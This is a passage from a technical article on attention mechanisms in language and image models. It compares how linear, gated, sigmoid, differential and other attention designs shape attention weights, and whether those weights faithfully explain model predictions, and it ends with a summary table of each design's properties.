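The dot products act as weights, although the model never computes them one by one. In the running example they are 4, 2 and 0. If each token's contribution halves at every step, token 1 is two steps back and keeps a quarter of its dot product, while token 2 keeps half, so the implied weights are 1, 1 and 0. Such weights have no fixed total and can be negative. Anyone who wants an attention map has to calculate it separately, including the fading.

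Kimi K3 uses a more elaborate version in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers also remove outdated material from the table before adding a new token, so an old token's implied weight depends on the keys that came after it. The other 24 layers have ordinary attention maps and output gates, so a map averaged over "all layers" would cover only about a quarter of them.

The reason for accepting this is that it saves memory. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that stored keys, values and tables take about 24 gibibytes at a million tokens, compared with roughly 2,600 gibibytes for a model of the same depth that uses ordinary attention throughout. The estimate relies on some dimensions that Moonshot has not published.

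### Do redesigned weights explain more?

Bae and colleagues argue that the lower weight on the first token suggests that their weights "better reflect token-level relevance". Their only evidence for this claim about faithfulness is that the first token's weight fell, and the weight that left this sink could have moved to relevant or irrelevant words. Qiu and colleagues' figures are strong evidence that gates remove sinks, but they also don't show whether the weight moves to relevant words, so they don't establish that the weights are better explanations.

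Tao and colleagues planted relevant passages in distracting text and measured how strongly attention favoured them. With one passage, the ratio of attention on the evidence to that on the distractors was 0.27 in the standard 7-billion-parameter model, 0.24 with normalised queries and keys, and 0.34 with their own design. The normalised model also had the lowest ratio with two or three passages and on mixed tasks. Normalisation gives the score a cleaner geometric meaning, but here it didn't bring more attention to the evidence. The experiment didn't test whether the models' predictions depended on these weights.

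One example from Govindarajan and colleagues does involve an intervention. On a photograph of several macaws, a map based partly on attention showed a standard image model concentrating on a few of the birds. Covering that region with noise made the model misidentify the species. The QUEST model spread its attention over more birds and still gave the right answer with some of them obscured. Govindarajan and colleagues present this robustness as an advantage of QUEST, which it is. But as a test of explanations, the example also favours the standard model, because its map correctly pointed to the birds its answer depended on. One photograph isn't enough to tell which model has the more faithful maps.

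Document selection in Gollapudi and colleagues' model is better evidence that attention scores can identify text the model doesn't need, since hiding more than 97 per cent of the documents greatly improved its answers. But the selection used ordinary query-key products, summed over the heads of one layer. The result supports using scores from a suitable layer of a model trained for retrieval, and doesn't support a new formula for the weights.

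A direct test would be to train matched models with different attention designs, rank tokens by their weights, and remove the highest-ranked ones. For a fair comparison, the ranking would also have to account for factors the attention map leaves out. The table lists these factors along with the other properties of each design. The length and direction of the projected values matter in every design, so the last column lists only additional factors.

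| Design | Range of a weight | Sum of a row | Can be negative? | What a zero means | What to multiply in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | masked | nothing |
| Normalised queries and keys | 0 to 1, with a limit on the ratio between weights | 1 | no | masked | nothing |
| Shared query and key projection | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | masked | nothing |
| Extra sink term | 0 to 1 | below 1 | no | masked | nothing |
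| Gate on the output | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | masked | the current token's gate |
| Gate on the values | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | masked | each attended token's gate |
| Affine scaling | depends on the factor | depends on the factor | yes, slightly | masked, or factor and correction cancel | nothing, if the map shows the final weights |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 0 to the number of visible tokens | no | masked | nothing |
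| ReLU, divided by text length | 0 upwards | 0 upwards | no | masked, or a score of 0 or less | nothing |
| Differential | −λ to 1 | 1 − λ | yes | masked, or the two maps cancel | any later rescaling of the output |
| Sparse selection | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | masked, or never compared | nothing |
| Linear | no limits | no fixed total | yes | query and key at a right angle, or faded away | the fading, and any output gate |
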